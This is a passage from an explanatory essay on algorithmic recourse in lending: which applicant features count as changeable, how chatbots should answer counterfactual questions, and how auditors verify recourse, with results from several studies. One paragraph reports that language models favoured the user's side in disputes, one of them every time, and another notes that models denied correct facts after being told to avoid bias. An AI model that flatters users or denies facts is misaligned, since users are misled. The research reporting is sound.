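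GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation could deny it.

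Some of the expected answers are value judgements. One set of questions is about whether there should be more effort to recruit Black or white Americans into particular occupations, and the expected answer is yes if the group is underrepresented. People who oppose affirmative action would disagree with those answers. Wang and colleagues recognise this and let users choose which sets to apply. The factual questions are stronger evidence that identical treatment can be a mistake.

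Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested newer models on the four sets that involve values. They suspected that models could recognise relevant differences but fell back on equal treatment because it was simpler. They therefore had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Question set | Difference awareness, asked directly | Difference awareness, two steps | All questions right, asked directly | All questions right, two steps |
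|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Offensive statements | 27.1% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

The extra step made the model better at noticing differences on every set. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, it also made the model distinguish groups too often, so overall accuracy fell. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the expected answer to the first step, accuracy on affirmative action rose to 85.9%. The model's main difficulty there was deciding whether group membership mattered, not working out what followed from it. A chatbot that advises people would often fail if it always ignored traits or always considered them, because whether they matter depends on the question.

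### "What if I had been born a man?"

Users also ask hypothetical questions about themselves. Suppose the invented applicant is a woman and asks the chatbot what her career would look like if she had been born male. The chatbot could refuse, answer from statistics about men and women, or state some assumptions and work out what follows.

The case for refusing is that the chatbot knows little about her life and may fill the gaps with stereotypes or present an average as a fact about her. Refusal is most appropriate when someone else is asking, such as a manager who wants to know how an employee would have performed as a man. But she is asking about herself, and refusing could hide well-documented differences in pay. The models that denied women's overrepresentation after being told to be unbiased made much the same mistake.

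Statistics give her something she can check and perhaps use when negotiating her pay. Suppose men in her occupation earn 15% more than women on average, but only 5% more than women with the same hours and experience. She earns 32,000, so the first figure suggests a man would earn 36,800 and the second suggests 33,600. Neither estimate is a finding about her, and they differ because the first lets hours and experience vary as they do between men and women generally, while the second holds them fixed.

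Her circumstances can help her choose between the two figures. If she looks after her mother because her family expected a daughter to do it, being born a man might have left her free to work longer hours, so 36,800 is the better rough guide. If she is an only child who would have looked after her mother anyway, 33,600 is better. A chatbot can help her make that judgement by giving both figures and the assumption behind each. It could add that the lender would have refused her at either salary if nothing else about her application had changed.

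Stating assumptions makes the answer longer, and precise figures can make a guess look like knowledge. The chatbot may also choose assumptions that suit the user. Christian and Mazor gave two models both sides of 60 disputes and varied only which side belonged to the user and which came first. Both models tended to favour the user's side, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in every dispute. If an applicant writes "I'm sure I'd be a director by now", the chatbot may therefore choose assumptions that support her belief. As a partial safeguard, it can include at least one assumption under which being a man would have changed little.

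The chatbot can best answer most such questions by stating its assumptions and giving statistics as evidence for them. The only thing it should decline to do is claim to know how her life would have gone.

### What developers' rules say

Developers publish rules for their models, but these give more guidance on discrimination than on which features of a person can change. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes equal and fair treatment among the values Claude should weigh. It tells Claude not to help businesses discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics. It also warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on inconclusive signs. It doesn't specify which facts about a person can change, or which ones Claude should not suggest changing.

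The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for consistent treatment of similar cases. They also told models not to discriminate on behalf of OpenAI or a developer without proper authority and a lawful basis. The October 2026 version organises its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency and care are both reasons to be careful with advice about someone's family or religion, but neither settles whether a chatbot should treat citizenship, marital status or caring for a parent as changeable.

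A ban on discrimination wouldn't stop a chatbot from advising every applicant with a dependent parent to consider a care home, because the chatbot would be treating men and women, young and old, alike. A lender that doesn't want its chatbot to give that advice has to write its own rule against it.

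## Writing down which features are fixed, for whom and for what purpose

A lender would do better to fill in one form covering every feature, and make its scoring software, advice tool and chatbot all follow it. If it bans bad advice one case at a time, it will miss some cases. The labels in current software record too little for such a form. The package by Altmeyer and colleagues stores only the direction in which a feature may move. *ElliCE* also lets a designer set a range to limit how far the feature moves. Neither label records what the entry refers to, who can change it or why the designer restricted it.

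### A form for the invented lender

Here is such a form for the lender's four features and for gender, which this lender keeps only to match applicants with their past accounts. (Some lenders may not lawfully hold it at all.)

| | Income | Age | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the entry refer to? | Yearly pay before tax, from payslips | Full years since birth | Payments missed in the last 24 months | Yearly repayments as a percentage of income | The gender the applicant gives |
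| Who can change it? | The applicant, if an employer agrees | Nobody | Nobody, once a payment is late | The applicant, by repaying debt or earning more | The lender, when the applicant asks |
| In which direction? | Either | Up | Down as old ones pass 24 months, up with new ones | Either; it falls when income rises | Any |
| How fast? | Up by at most 8,000 in a year | One a year | On known dates | Down by at most 10 points in a year | At once |
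| May the score use it? | Yes | Yes, while the law allows it and repayment data support it | Yes | Yes | No |
| May the lender recommend changing it? | Yes, upwards | No | No, but it may say when each one will drop out | Yes, downwards | No |
| May testers vary it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the lender disclose its role? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including that the score ignores it |
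| Why? | Pay affects ability to repay | Nobody can act on it, but an applicant may want to contest its use | It helps predict repayment, but nobody can undo it | Other debts compete with this one | It is no reason to refuse a loan |
| How can the applicant correct an error? | Send newer payslips | Show an identity document | Dispute it with the company that reported it | Send a creditor's statement | Ask the lender |
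| When does the lender review this? | July 2027 or the next refit of the score | The next refit | The next refit | July 2027 or the next refit | When the matching software changes |

The age column has a "no" for recommending changes and a "yes" for the other three permissions, which a single label couldn't record. The missed payments column lets the tool recommend that the applicant wait a year, which a search over the applicant's own actions could not find.

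The review dates matter because advice can become outdated when many people follow it. If many refused applicants follow the same recommendation, next year's applicants will differ from the people whose records were used to train the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the lender refits its model to the new applicants, the line between approval and refusal may move, and the old recommendation may no longer work.

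The risk depends on what the lender recommends. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) model what happens when advice leads people to change features without becoming better borrowers. The predictions of the lender's model get worse, the lender retrains it, and the advice fails. Their experiments on real and partly artificial credit data suggest that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game the score. A lender should therefore write "yes" in the recommendation row only if the change would also help the person repay, which rules out advice to switch browsers.

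### Who should fill it in

The developer who sells the software can build the form and prevent the program from running until every row is filled in. That would be safer than letting unlabelled features change freely, as the package by Altmeyer and colleagues does. But a developer can't know whether a particular lender's income column holds pay before or after tax, or which country's law applies.

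The lender knows both, so it has to write down most of the facts, but it also has an interest in what gets written. Barocas and colleagues observe that neither the law nor the technical proposals specify how difficult each change is or which features depend on which, so the decision-maker can settle every doubt in its own favour. They also question whether anyone could list all the limits in advance, because it isn't always obvious which actions would change a feature.

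A regulator has less to gain and can set the same permissions for every lender, as Regulation B does for the use of age. But a regulator would be much worse at estimating how fast an applicant could pay off a debt, which the applicant knows best.

It makes sense to give different parties control over different rows of the form. The regulator limits the permissions, and the lender records the facts and has to support them with evidence. When the lender gives advice, the applicant can overrule it about their own abilities. If an applicant says they can't earn more and the lender disagrees, the lender loses little by looking for another plan. A personal copy of the form for the applicant who cares for a parent would differ in the income column, which would show that their income can't rise until the care arrangements change.

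### Asking applicants what they can change

Budde and colleagues put this personal copy into mathematical form. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out features a person can't act on at all, from soft constraints, which express how difficult the person would find the remaining changes. For a person u, the search becomes:

choose an action A to minimise cost_u(A), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x₀), A in F_u, and x′ plausible

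Here x′ is the profile that the action would lead to. F_u contains the permitted actions that this person can carry out, and cost_u gives more weight to the features they find harder to change. F_u contains no rise in income for the carer, but it contains one with a high cost_u for someone who could work longer hours and would hate it.

The system could ask people to say which features they can change, to rank those features by difficulty as well, or to give each a difficulty score. Budde and colleagues had no representative data on how real people would answer, so they drew the answers at random. They then tested two ways of finding advice. One was the slow search described earlier, which accepts only realistic profiles and so often fails when people can change few features. The other was a neural network they had trained to produce recommendations quickly.

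When people could change only one feature instead of four, the network still reversed 84% of refusals, down from almost all of them, but the share of its recommendations that led to a realistic profile fell from 89% to 26%. A profile counted as realistic if it was at least as likely, given the data, as the person's present one. A lender that measured only reversed decisions would think the network much better than the slow search and miss that the network often recommended profiles that hardly any borrower has.

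The loss was smaller on the real records in Give Me Some Credit. When the experimenters let each person change a random selection of the four features, the network's share of reversals fell from 88% to 75%, and its share of realistic profiles fell from 96% to 89%.

Soft constraints did less damage because they leave every option open. When people only ranked the four features, the slow search still succeeded for 96% of them. But for 44% it recommended changing the feature they had ranked hardest to change, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. Using the rankings cut the network's figure from 85% to 3%, though its share of realistic profiles fell to 53%. If someone can't change their hardest feature at all, a ranking can still leave them with useless advice. The form therefore needs an "I can't" box as well as a difficulty scale, just as a heavy penalty on removing a headscarf wasn't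 enough to rule it out.

Budde and colleagues also tested whether shared labels can hide differences between groups. Each person could change only two features, but the pair varied from person to person. A "privileged" profile made income and savings more likely to be changeable, while the other profile favoured the size and length of the loan. In one version, 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people got the privileged profile. Although race affected nothing else in the data, the recommendations now differed by race in plausibility and in the effort they required, which had not happened with shared labels. Non-white women were worst off.

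Under the shared labels, women received more demanding and less realistic recommendations than men. The gap grew even when the experimenters assigned the profiles at random, and it grew more when they gave the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners.

We can't infer anything about real lenders from the size of these gaps, because the researchers invented both the profiles and the link with race, as they acknowledge. But the experiment does show that a lender can't establish that its advice is equally useful to different groups by applying one set of labels to everybody. It has to ask people, or at least study what they manage to do.

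Asking works only if people answer truthfully. Budde and colleagues assume they will, because someone who hides an option only gets worse advice. That seems right for the invented lender, whose threshold doesn't depend on the answers. It would no longer be right if the state paid people who had no workable plan. Budde and colleagues acknowledge that such help could tempt people to exaggerate their limits.

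### Why locking a feature is not enough

Locking age affects what the advice tool recommends but not the score. Other features may carry the same information as age.

Suppose the lender writes "no" in the row on whether the score may use age. It replaces the age term with 0.03 points for each year since the applicant opened their first bank account, plus 0.54 points for everyone. An applicant of 27 who opened their first account at 18 gets 0.81 points, as before, and still scores 0.49. The form is accurate, but the score is unchanged for anyone who opened their first account at 18. An otherwise identical applicant who moved to the country at 25 and opened their first account then gets only 0.60 points, so the proxy also penalises immigrants.

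The useless advice can also return if the form locks age but records that years since the first account can rise. The tool may then recommend an account that is 17 years older, which means waiting until age 44. To prevent this, the lender has to label the proxy by what changes it, which here is the passage of time.

Another approach is to change the model itself. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, propose using mutability labels while a model is still learning. (Three of the four also wrote the package mentioned above.) For a lender, the main steps would be:

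1. Take some past applicants and search for changes that would make the current model approve them, obeying the mutability labels.
2. Pair each resulting profile with a real borrower who repaid.
3. Adjust the model so that it rates the real borrower higher and the artificial profile lower.
4. For any locked feature, copy the artificial profile's value onto the real borrower before making the adjustment.

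The fourth step protects the feature. In a simple linear model, the third step changes the weight on each feature in proportion to

real borrower's value − artificial profile's value

If the real borrower is 44 and the artificial profile is 27, the difference of 17 increases the weight on age. Copying 27 onto the real borrower makes the difference zero, which removes that increase, and the model has to distinguish the two by income, debt and the other features. The model is still trained on past repayments as usual, so it can learn to use age. The method also reuses half-finished profiles to make the model less sensitive to tiny, misleading changes in its inputs.

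Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for linear models under certain conditions, protecting a feature makes the model less sensitive to it relative to the others. One condition is that the features vary independently among people with the same outcome. Proxies usually violate this condition, since, for instance, older people will tend to have older bank accounts even among borrowers who repaid.

They tested the method on nine data sets, comparing it with ordinary training of the same kind of neural network. With some features locked, the average cost of a successful change, measured as distance from the original profile, fell by 18%. Three of the data sets describe people, and in those the locked feature was age:

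| Data | Cost of a successful change | Sensitivity to age, ordinary training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No clear change | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Taiwanese credit-card records | 18% higher | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 66% lower | 0.16 | 0.71 |

On both sets of credit records, one measure improved while the other worsened. The model for the Taiwanese records stopped responding to age, but successful changes required more effort. On the Give Me Some Credit records, changes required much less effort, but the model became over four times as sensitive to age. A lender that saw only the reduction in effort might conclude that age now mattered less, even though the model's measured sensitivity to age had risen.

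Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may have violated the assumptions of their proof, other parts of the training may have outweighed the protection, or their measure of sensitivity may not have suited these records. The Give Me Some Credit model also lost substantial accuracy. On the Taiwanese records, the search found a successful change for 74% of people, compared with 100% under ordinary training, although a longer search might have found more.

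They acknowledge that proxies can defeat the protection. They also warn that a model's owner could use the method to shift decisions onto features that are harder for some groups to change, such as education.

The method also lets a label meant for advice influence decisions, which a lender could easily miss. For example, a designer might reasonably mark missed payments as fixed, but training would then push the model to rely less on people's repayment records, which the lender has good reason to use. Training should reduce the model's reliance only on features with "no" in the row on use. Because the model could still rely on those features to some extent, the lender should also remove them and look for proxies.

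### Who gains from a wrong label

Suppose the lender reports how many refused applicants have a way to qualify. If it assumes that applicants can raise their income by up to 8,000 and lower their debt ratio by up to 10 points, it counts everyone who was within 0.52 points of qualifying. If a manager changes the limit on income increases to 16,000, it counts everyone who was within 0.84 points. The lender's figures improve, although no applicant can do anything they couldn't do before, and people who fail to find another 16,000 a year may blame themselves.

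The opposite error, treating a changeable feature as fixed, makes a refusal look inevitable. If the lender labels the debt ratio a historical record and locks it, the best score the invented applicant can reach is 0.81. The tool will report that nothing they can do would help, even though cutting their debts and earning more would have got them the loan.

A false label takes effect at an earlier stage than the explanation hacking that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe, because it determines which explanations the search can find. The lender can then truthfully say that the software picked the easiest plan or found none.

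A lender may have a reason not to tell rejected applicants how to get approved. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a bank that gains when a borrower repays and loses when one defaults. A refused applicant can follow the bank's advice or lie by copying the details of someone whose successful profile has become public. Each piece of advice describes a profile just good enough for approval, so it is useful to copy. In experiments on three data sets, giving advice to more people generally led fewer to follow it and more to lie. The bank therefore often does best by withholding advice from many applicants, and disadvantaged groups tend to lose most.

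The results show why a lender might be tempted to label a changeable feature as fixed, since telling an applicant "nothing would help" attracts less criticism than saying "we would rather not tell you". They don't show that real lenders do this, because the bank in this model withholds advice openly. Fear that applicants will lie is a weak excuse for the invented lender, which checks payslips and creditors' statements.

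Chen and colleagues favour subsidies that make honest changes easier, such as free lessons in managing money. In their experiments, large subsidies drew people away from lying and narrowed the gaps between groups. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups in who followed the advice, because only people who already found the changes fairly easy could benefit.

Lenders can also gain by offering recourse. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, describe Path to Apple Card, a programme that sets some rejected applicants steps towards getting Apple's credit card. One person had to pay off an old card and cut their card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. By January 2024, Apple had approved more than 200,000 people who completed the programme, but it doesn't invite everyone it rejects.

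In their model, completing the steps makes an applicant more profitable, and good borrowers find the steps no harder than bad ones do. When the steps can neither offset the loss on a bad borrower nor deter every bad borrower, the lender does best to reject low scores, accept high ones and set conditions for those in between. This middle band extends above the old threshold. Suppose the invented lender set conditions for scores from 0.85 to 1.10. An applicant at 0.90 would gain a chance, but one at 1.05, who would once have been approved outright, would first have to pay off some debt. Describing the condition as easy makes it seem to help both applicants, when it helps only the first.

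These incentives are a reason not to rely solely on the lender's own estimate of how fast a feature can change. If the lender claims that income can rise by 16,000 in a year, it should have to show how many refused applicants managed that. A single applicant who has paid off a loan is enough to disprove a claim that the debt ratio is fixed.

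## Auditing the choice in a deployed system

Once a lender has written down what applicants can change, an auditor can use those labels and the scoring model to count the refused applicants who have no way to qualify. Ordinary advice software is poorly suited to this because it may miss a plan for qualifying that does exist. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats proving that no plan exists as a separate task, called recourse verification.

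### Listing every profile a person can reach

The method first makes a list, using only the person's profile and the labels:

1. Start with the person's present profile.
2. Find the smallest permitted change that leads to a profile not yet on the list, along with anything that must change as a result.
3. Add the new profile, and repeat until no permitted change leads to another one.

The finished list is the person's reachable set. The auditor then runs the model on every profile in it. If the model approves at least one, the person has recourse. If the model refuses them all and the list is complete, the auditor has proved that the refusal is a fixed prediction. If the auditor stopped listing early and found no approval, the result is inconclusive.

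Suppose the invented applicant can raise their income by up to 8,000 in steps of 1,000, and cut their debt ratio by up to 10 points in steps of one. That makes 9 × 11 = 99 reachable profiles. The lender would approve only one, with an income of 40,000 and a ratio of 20%. A search that tried a few dozen profiles at random would probably miss it.

The proof depends on the step sizes as well as the labels. With steps of 3,000 in income and 4 points in the ratio, the list has nine profiles, the best scores 0.89, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the applicant has no plan. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover continuous features. An auditor who divides income into steps should at least include the highest income the person can reach.

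The lists grow very quickly with the number of features, so the method splits the features into groups that don't affect one another and makes a separate list for each group. The lists don't depend on the model, so the auditor can reuse them for any model the lender is considering. Kothari and colleagues did this with three kinds of model, two of which (boosted trees and random forests) combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused people who had no way to qualify.

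| Records | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity records, the boosted trees and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender who chose the boosted trees could spare many people a refusal they could not change, with almost no loss of accuracy. The choice is harder on the Give Me Some Credit data, where the random forest left almost nobody without a plan but was clearly worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

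The advice program DiCE gave a misleading picture of the same people. Among those the boosted trees rejected for a home equity loan, it recommended an impossible change to 42% and found no change to recommend for 43%. About half of the people in the second group did have a way to qualify.

An example in the paper shows how an accurate model can permanently exclude people. Of 150 borrowers, 42 are at least 60 years old and have applied before. Of these, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid, so the most accurate rule is to refuse all 42. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so none of them can ever qualify. A lender that follows this rule also stops learning whether people in this group repay, because it only observes repayment on loans it makes.

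### Changing a label and counting who loses recourse

Suppose the invented applicant lives on a fixed disability benefit, so their income can't rise. The reachable set shrinks from 99 profiles to 11, the best reachable score falls from 1.01 to 0.69, and the refusal becomes a fixed prediction. The model hasn't changed, and it gives benefit income as many points as wages, so an auditor who examined only the scoring rule would see nothing wrong with how it treats benefits.

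An auditor can repeat this across a population to find out how much a disputed label matters:

1. Take everyone the lender refused in some period, and keep the model fixed.
2. Verify recourse for each person under the lender's own labels.
3. Change one disputed label for the people it may not fit, and verify again.
4. Count the people who had a plan before and have none now, separately for each group.

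Here is what the result might look like for 1,000 refused applicants, after the auditor freezes income for everyone on a fixed benefit:

| Group | Refused | Had a plan under the lender's labels | Have a plan after the change | Share who lost recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed disability benefit | 100 | 60 | 15 | 45% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 540 | 540 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 555 | 4.5% |

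Under the lender's labels, the two groups look equally well off, with 60% of each having a plan. The overall loss of 4.5% also looks small, so the problem is visible only in the breakdown by group. The auditor should also report the figures as a share of all applicants, because a lender that refuses one group much more often will leave a larger share of that group without a plan, even if the shares among refused people match.

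An auditor who changes one feature's label at a time can miss some of the people affected. Someone who could qualify by either earning more or clearing debts still has a way to qualify if the auditor treats one of those features as immutable, but not if the auditor treats both that way.

Kothari and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the home equity records with a logistic regression, using the 2019 search method by Ustun, Spangher and Liu. The search found a plan for 99.9% of refused people when the labels recorded only which features are fixed and which values are possible, and for 85.9% when the labels also recorded directions. The true figure, which also accounts for links between features, was 77.8%. A lender using only the first set of labels could therefore have reported that almost everyone had recourse.

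Stricter labels never give a person a new way to reverse a refusal, so a refusal that is irreversible under the loosest proposed labels is irreversible under all the others. When people disagree about the labels, Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend testing with only the constraints that everyone accepts. They would use this test to flag a harmful model but not to certify a safe one, because individuals face further limits that the test leaves out.

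### Finding whole groups before anyone applies

A lender's records of past applicants may not represent next year's applicants. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng et al., 2025) therefore tests every possible applicant within a range of profiles, including kinds of people who don't appear in the lender's records. It calls a range confined if everyone in it would get a fixed prediction, and responsive if everyone in it would have recourse. A range that contains both kinds of people is neither confined nor responsive.

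The invented lender has a confined region. Take people on a fixed income of at most 32,000 who have missed at least two payments, have a debt ratio of at least 30% and are no older than 37. If the ratio can fall by at most 10 points, the best score anyone in this group can reach is

1.28 (income) + 1.11 (age) − 1.00 (missed payments) − 0.40 (debt ratio) = 0.99

The lender would refuse them all, whatever they did. The calculation requires no data about real applicants, and it shows that age affects the outcome, because a 38-year-old in the same position could reach 1.02.

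The general method, called ReVer, relies on a result from 1902 known as Farkas' lemma. A set of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0 such that

Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1

Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up then gives 0 ≤ −1, a contradiction. In the lender's case, the inequalities are the limits on each feature and the requirement that the score reach 1.00, and their weighted sum gives 1.00 ≤ 0.99. ReVer searches for the weights and the widest range of profiles at the same time, so each region it reports comes with a proof.

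Lawless and colleagues tested logistic regression models on two sets of credit records and on Twitter accounts, where the task was to detect automated accounts. They formed groups by fixing the features that people can't change, such as age, and checked each group with ReVer. They also tried the simpler approach of checking only the people in the training records.

| | Home equity loans | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter accounts |
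|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,842 | 120,268 | 1,438 |
| Groups tested | 155 | 715 | 20 |
| Responsive | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.0% |
| Confined | 0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 45.8% | 21.6% | 70.0% |
| Wrongly passed as responsive by the simpler check | 37.4% | 12.0% | 15.0% |

The last row overstates how badly the simpler check would usually do in practice, because a group fails if even one conceivable person in it lacks recourse, whether or not anyone like that ever applies. In records they had set aside, the researchers found such people in wrongly passed groups that made up 1.9%, 3.1% and 15.0% of all groups. A lender with millions of applicants would meet more such people.

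They also audited a risk score that Pennsylvania publishes for use in criminal sentencing. It adds up points for 37 features and rates anyone with fewer than 5 points as low risk. The researchers had no data on defendants, only the published points. They labelled age and gender fixed and everything else changeable, including past convictions. No one can erase a conviction, but these labels let them test whether age and gender alone could rule out a low-risk rating. Using ReVer, they found two groups for whom they do, including men aged 21 to 25, who can't get a low-risk rating with even the mildest possible record. Young men do reoffend more often, and Lawless and colleagues leave it to the people responsible for sentencing to decide whether this is acceptable.

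ReVer works only for linear models, and it can give a developer a long list of excluded groups. When the researchers searched among all plausible people, they found at least 100 confined regions in each of the three data sets.

### Whether recourse costs some groups more

Even when everyone has a plan, some people may face much more work than others. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, restated here in round figures. Two groups both earn 40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000 in the first group and 5,000 in the second. A lender approves everyone who earns more than 40,000, which is half of each group. But the average refused person is about 8,000 short in the first group and about 4,000 short in the second.

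An earlier proposal, by Gupta and colleagues in 2019, compares groups by how far their refused members are from approval on average. Like the first recourse methods, it ignores the way that changing one feature changes others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace distance with r(v), the cost of the cheapest action that would get a person with profile v approved once its consequences have followed. This gives two measures:

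group gap = |average r(v) in group a − average r(v) in group a′|

individual gap = the largest value of |r(v) − r(v′)| for anyone in the data

Each average covers the group's refused members. In the second measure, v′ is the profile the same person would have had in another group, according to a causal model. A group gap of zero doesn't guarantee an individual gap of zero, because unfairness to some members of a group can cancel out favours to others.

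Suppose the invented applicant is a woman, and a causal model implies that she would earn 3,000 more as a man, with nothing else different. If 1,000 of extra income or one point off the debt ratio counts as one unit of effort, her easiest plan is to earn 8,000 more and cut the ratio by 9.5 points, a total of 17.5 units. As a man, she would start from a score of 0.61 and need to earn 8,000 more and cut the ratio by 3.5 points, a total of 11.5 units. The lender would have refused her either way, so its decision about her satisfies counterfactual fairness, but she still needs six more units of effort to get approved because she is a woman.

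Using only features that group membership doesn't influence can close the individual gap, but in one simulation this reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 65.3%. Adding the background factors behind the other features kept accuracy at 86.7%, but the experimenters knew those factors because they had generated the data. A lender would have to estimate them using assumptions it can't test. The guarantee also requires that the same actions be available to the person, and equally difficult, in either group, which is false if one group lives on fixed benefits.

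The labels also affect these measures in other ways. In a case study on the Adult census records, the researchers compared counterfactual versions of a married man under 38 with a private-sector sales job. As an American, his lowest-cost plan was to complete professional school, at a cost of 6.2. As a foreigner, it was to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 64.2. No adviser should recommend a 92-hour week. With a realistic limit on working hours, he might have had no plan as a foreigner, leaving no cost to compare.

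The average change required to qualify leaves out everyone who has no plan for qualifying. In the invented population, the lender refused 100 people on benefits, and 85 of them have no way to qualify. The other 15 were the closest to approval, and none needs to lower their debt ratio by more than 10 points. Their average required change may well be smaller than everyone else's, in which case an auditor who reported only averages would make the lender look generous to people on benefits. An audit has to report the share of people without a plan alongside the average.

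### After the audit

An audit describes one model on one date, but people need time to follow advice. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 40,000 within three months, but higher interest rates leave the debt ratio at 21% instead of 20%. The score is 0.99, so the lender refuses again.

De Toni and colleagues measured this effect by adding simulated trends to loan records. The software's advice worked for 78% to 92% of people when it was issued, depending on the method, but for 7% to 39% fifty time steps later. A method that forecast the trends declined less, from 82% to 72%, although its results varied widely between runs. The size of the decline depends on the trend. On the Adult records, one standard method fell only from 98% to 97%. The researchers invented the trends, so a real lender can't use these figures to estimate how long its advice will last.

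Recalculating the advice when the person comes back doesn't solve the problem, because following the new advice also takes time. Another option is a safety margin, which means asking people to do more than they need to today. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make it too small. Margins also take options away. The invented applicant can't get past 1.01, so a lender that recommended only plans reaching 1.05 would tell them that nothing would work.

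*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that demanding durable advice shifts the burden onto applicants and widens gaps between groups. It proposes that developers help by choosing model updates under which earlier advice still works. This seems fairer, since the lender controls the update. Auditors could then check how many people with unexpired advice would lose their route to approval under the new version.

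Lenders should be careful with published claims that advice will still work after a model changes. *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the tests of two methods designed to produce such advice. For ROAR, 36 of 72 results came within 15% of the originals, and for SNS, 17 of 36 did. The figures on how often ROAR's advice survived mostly matched, and the larger discrepancies were in how much effort the advice required.

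Advice can also stop working if many people follow it. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if a model refitted to data that includes the people who followed it would still accept them. In their main example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs. Skilled programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the model scores active applicants higher and the software recommends more activity. Applicants can install a tool that posts to the site automatically every day. Once enough of them do, activity no longer indicates skill, and the refitted model gives it no weight.

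König and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, recommending only changes that make people better qualified, such as a degree, can also fail. In their example, a company accepts any profile for which at least 50% of people are qualified. Among people who have a degree and are active on GitHub, 55% are. The people the company refuses have neither a degree nor any activity, which also indicates that they work less well on their own. If they all get a degree, they end up with the same profile as the accepted applicants, but only about 18% of them are qualified. If the company then refits its model on data of which a fifth comes from after the advice, the qualified share for that profile falls to about 43%. The new model refuses everyone with that profile, including people who never needed advice.

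They also show that such failures can't happen under some common conditions, for instance if the unrecorded influences on a person are drawn afresh each time. In their simulations, advice aimed at real improvement kept working, while two standard methods did much worse. In a test based on college grades, refitting the model reduced the acceptance rate among people who had followed those methods' advice by nearly 80%. The experimenters had deliberately made the superficial changes easier so that those methods would recommend them. The test therefore shows that such advice can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

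### What an auditor needs to see

The auditor must be able to run the model on invented profiles, and using ReVer also requires knowing the model's weights. Access has to continue after each update, or the findings will describe a model the lender no longer uses. A chatbot has no complete list of reachable profiles, so the auditor can only sample its answers, for example with paired prompts.

The lender should give evidence for labeling each feature immutable or changeable, since it can improve its figures by choosing convenient labels. The auditor also needs the reasons and advice the lender actually sent, because a workable plan found by the software doesn't help applicants if the letter leaves it out.

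Evidence of what happened to people who followed the advice is the hardest to get. De Toni and colleagues report that banks keep records of people who apply again but seldom release them. They point to an EU law that gives approved researchers access to data from large online platforms, and suggest similar rules for other fields. Even complete bank records would not show what happened to people who didn't reapply. Suppose 1,000 people receive advice, 120 follow it and reapply, and the lender approves 108. The lender can truthfully report a success rate of 90%, but the other 880 may have borrowed elsewhere, tried and failed to follow the advice, or given up at once. An auditor would have to contact a sample of them to find out. It would also help to know whether the 108 repaid, because if they default unusually often, the next refit will probably make the model less likely to approve people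 who follow the same advice.

Some disagreements would remain even with all of this. Two causal models can fit the same records and imply different individual gaps. A fixed prediction can also be appropriate. Kothari and colleagues note that software for removing harmful posts should give fixed predictions so that people can't get past it with superficial edits, and a lender may have good grounds for refusing someone who has no realistic way to repay. Verification also can't detect an improper demand. If the lender's software approves an applicant only once she removes her headscarf, and the labels permit that change, the auditor will find an approved profile on the list and conclude that she has recourse.
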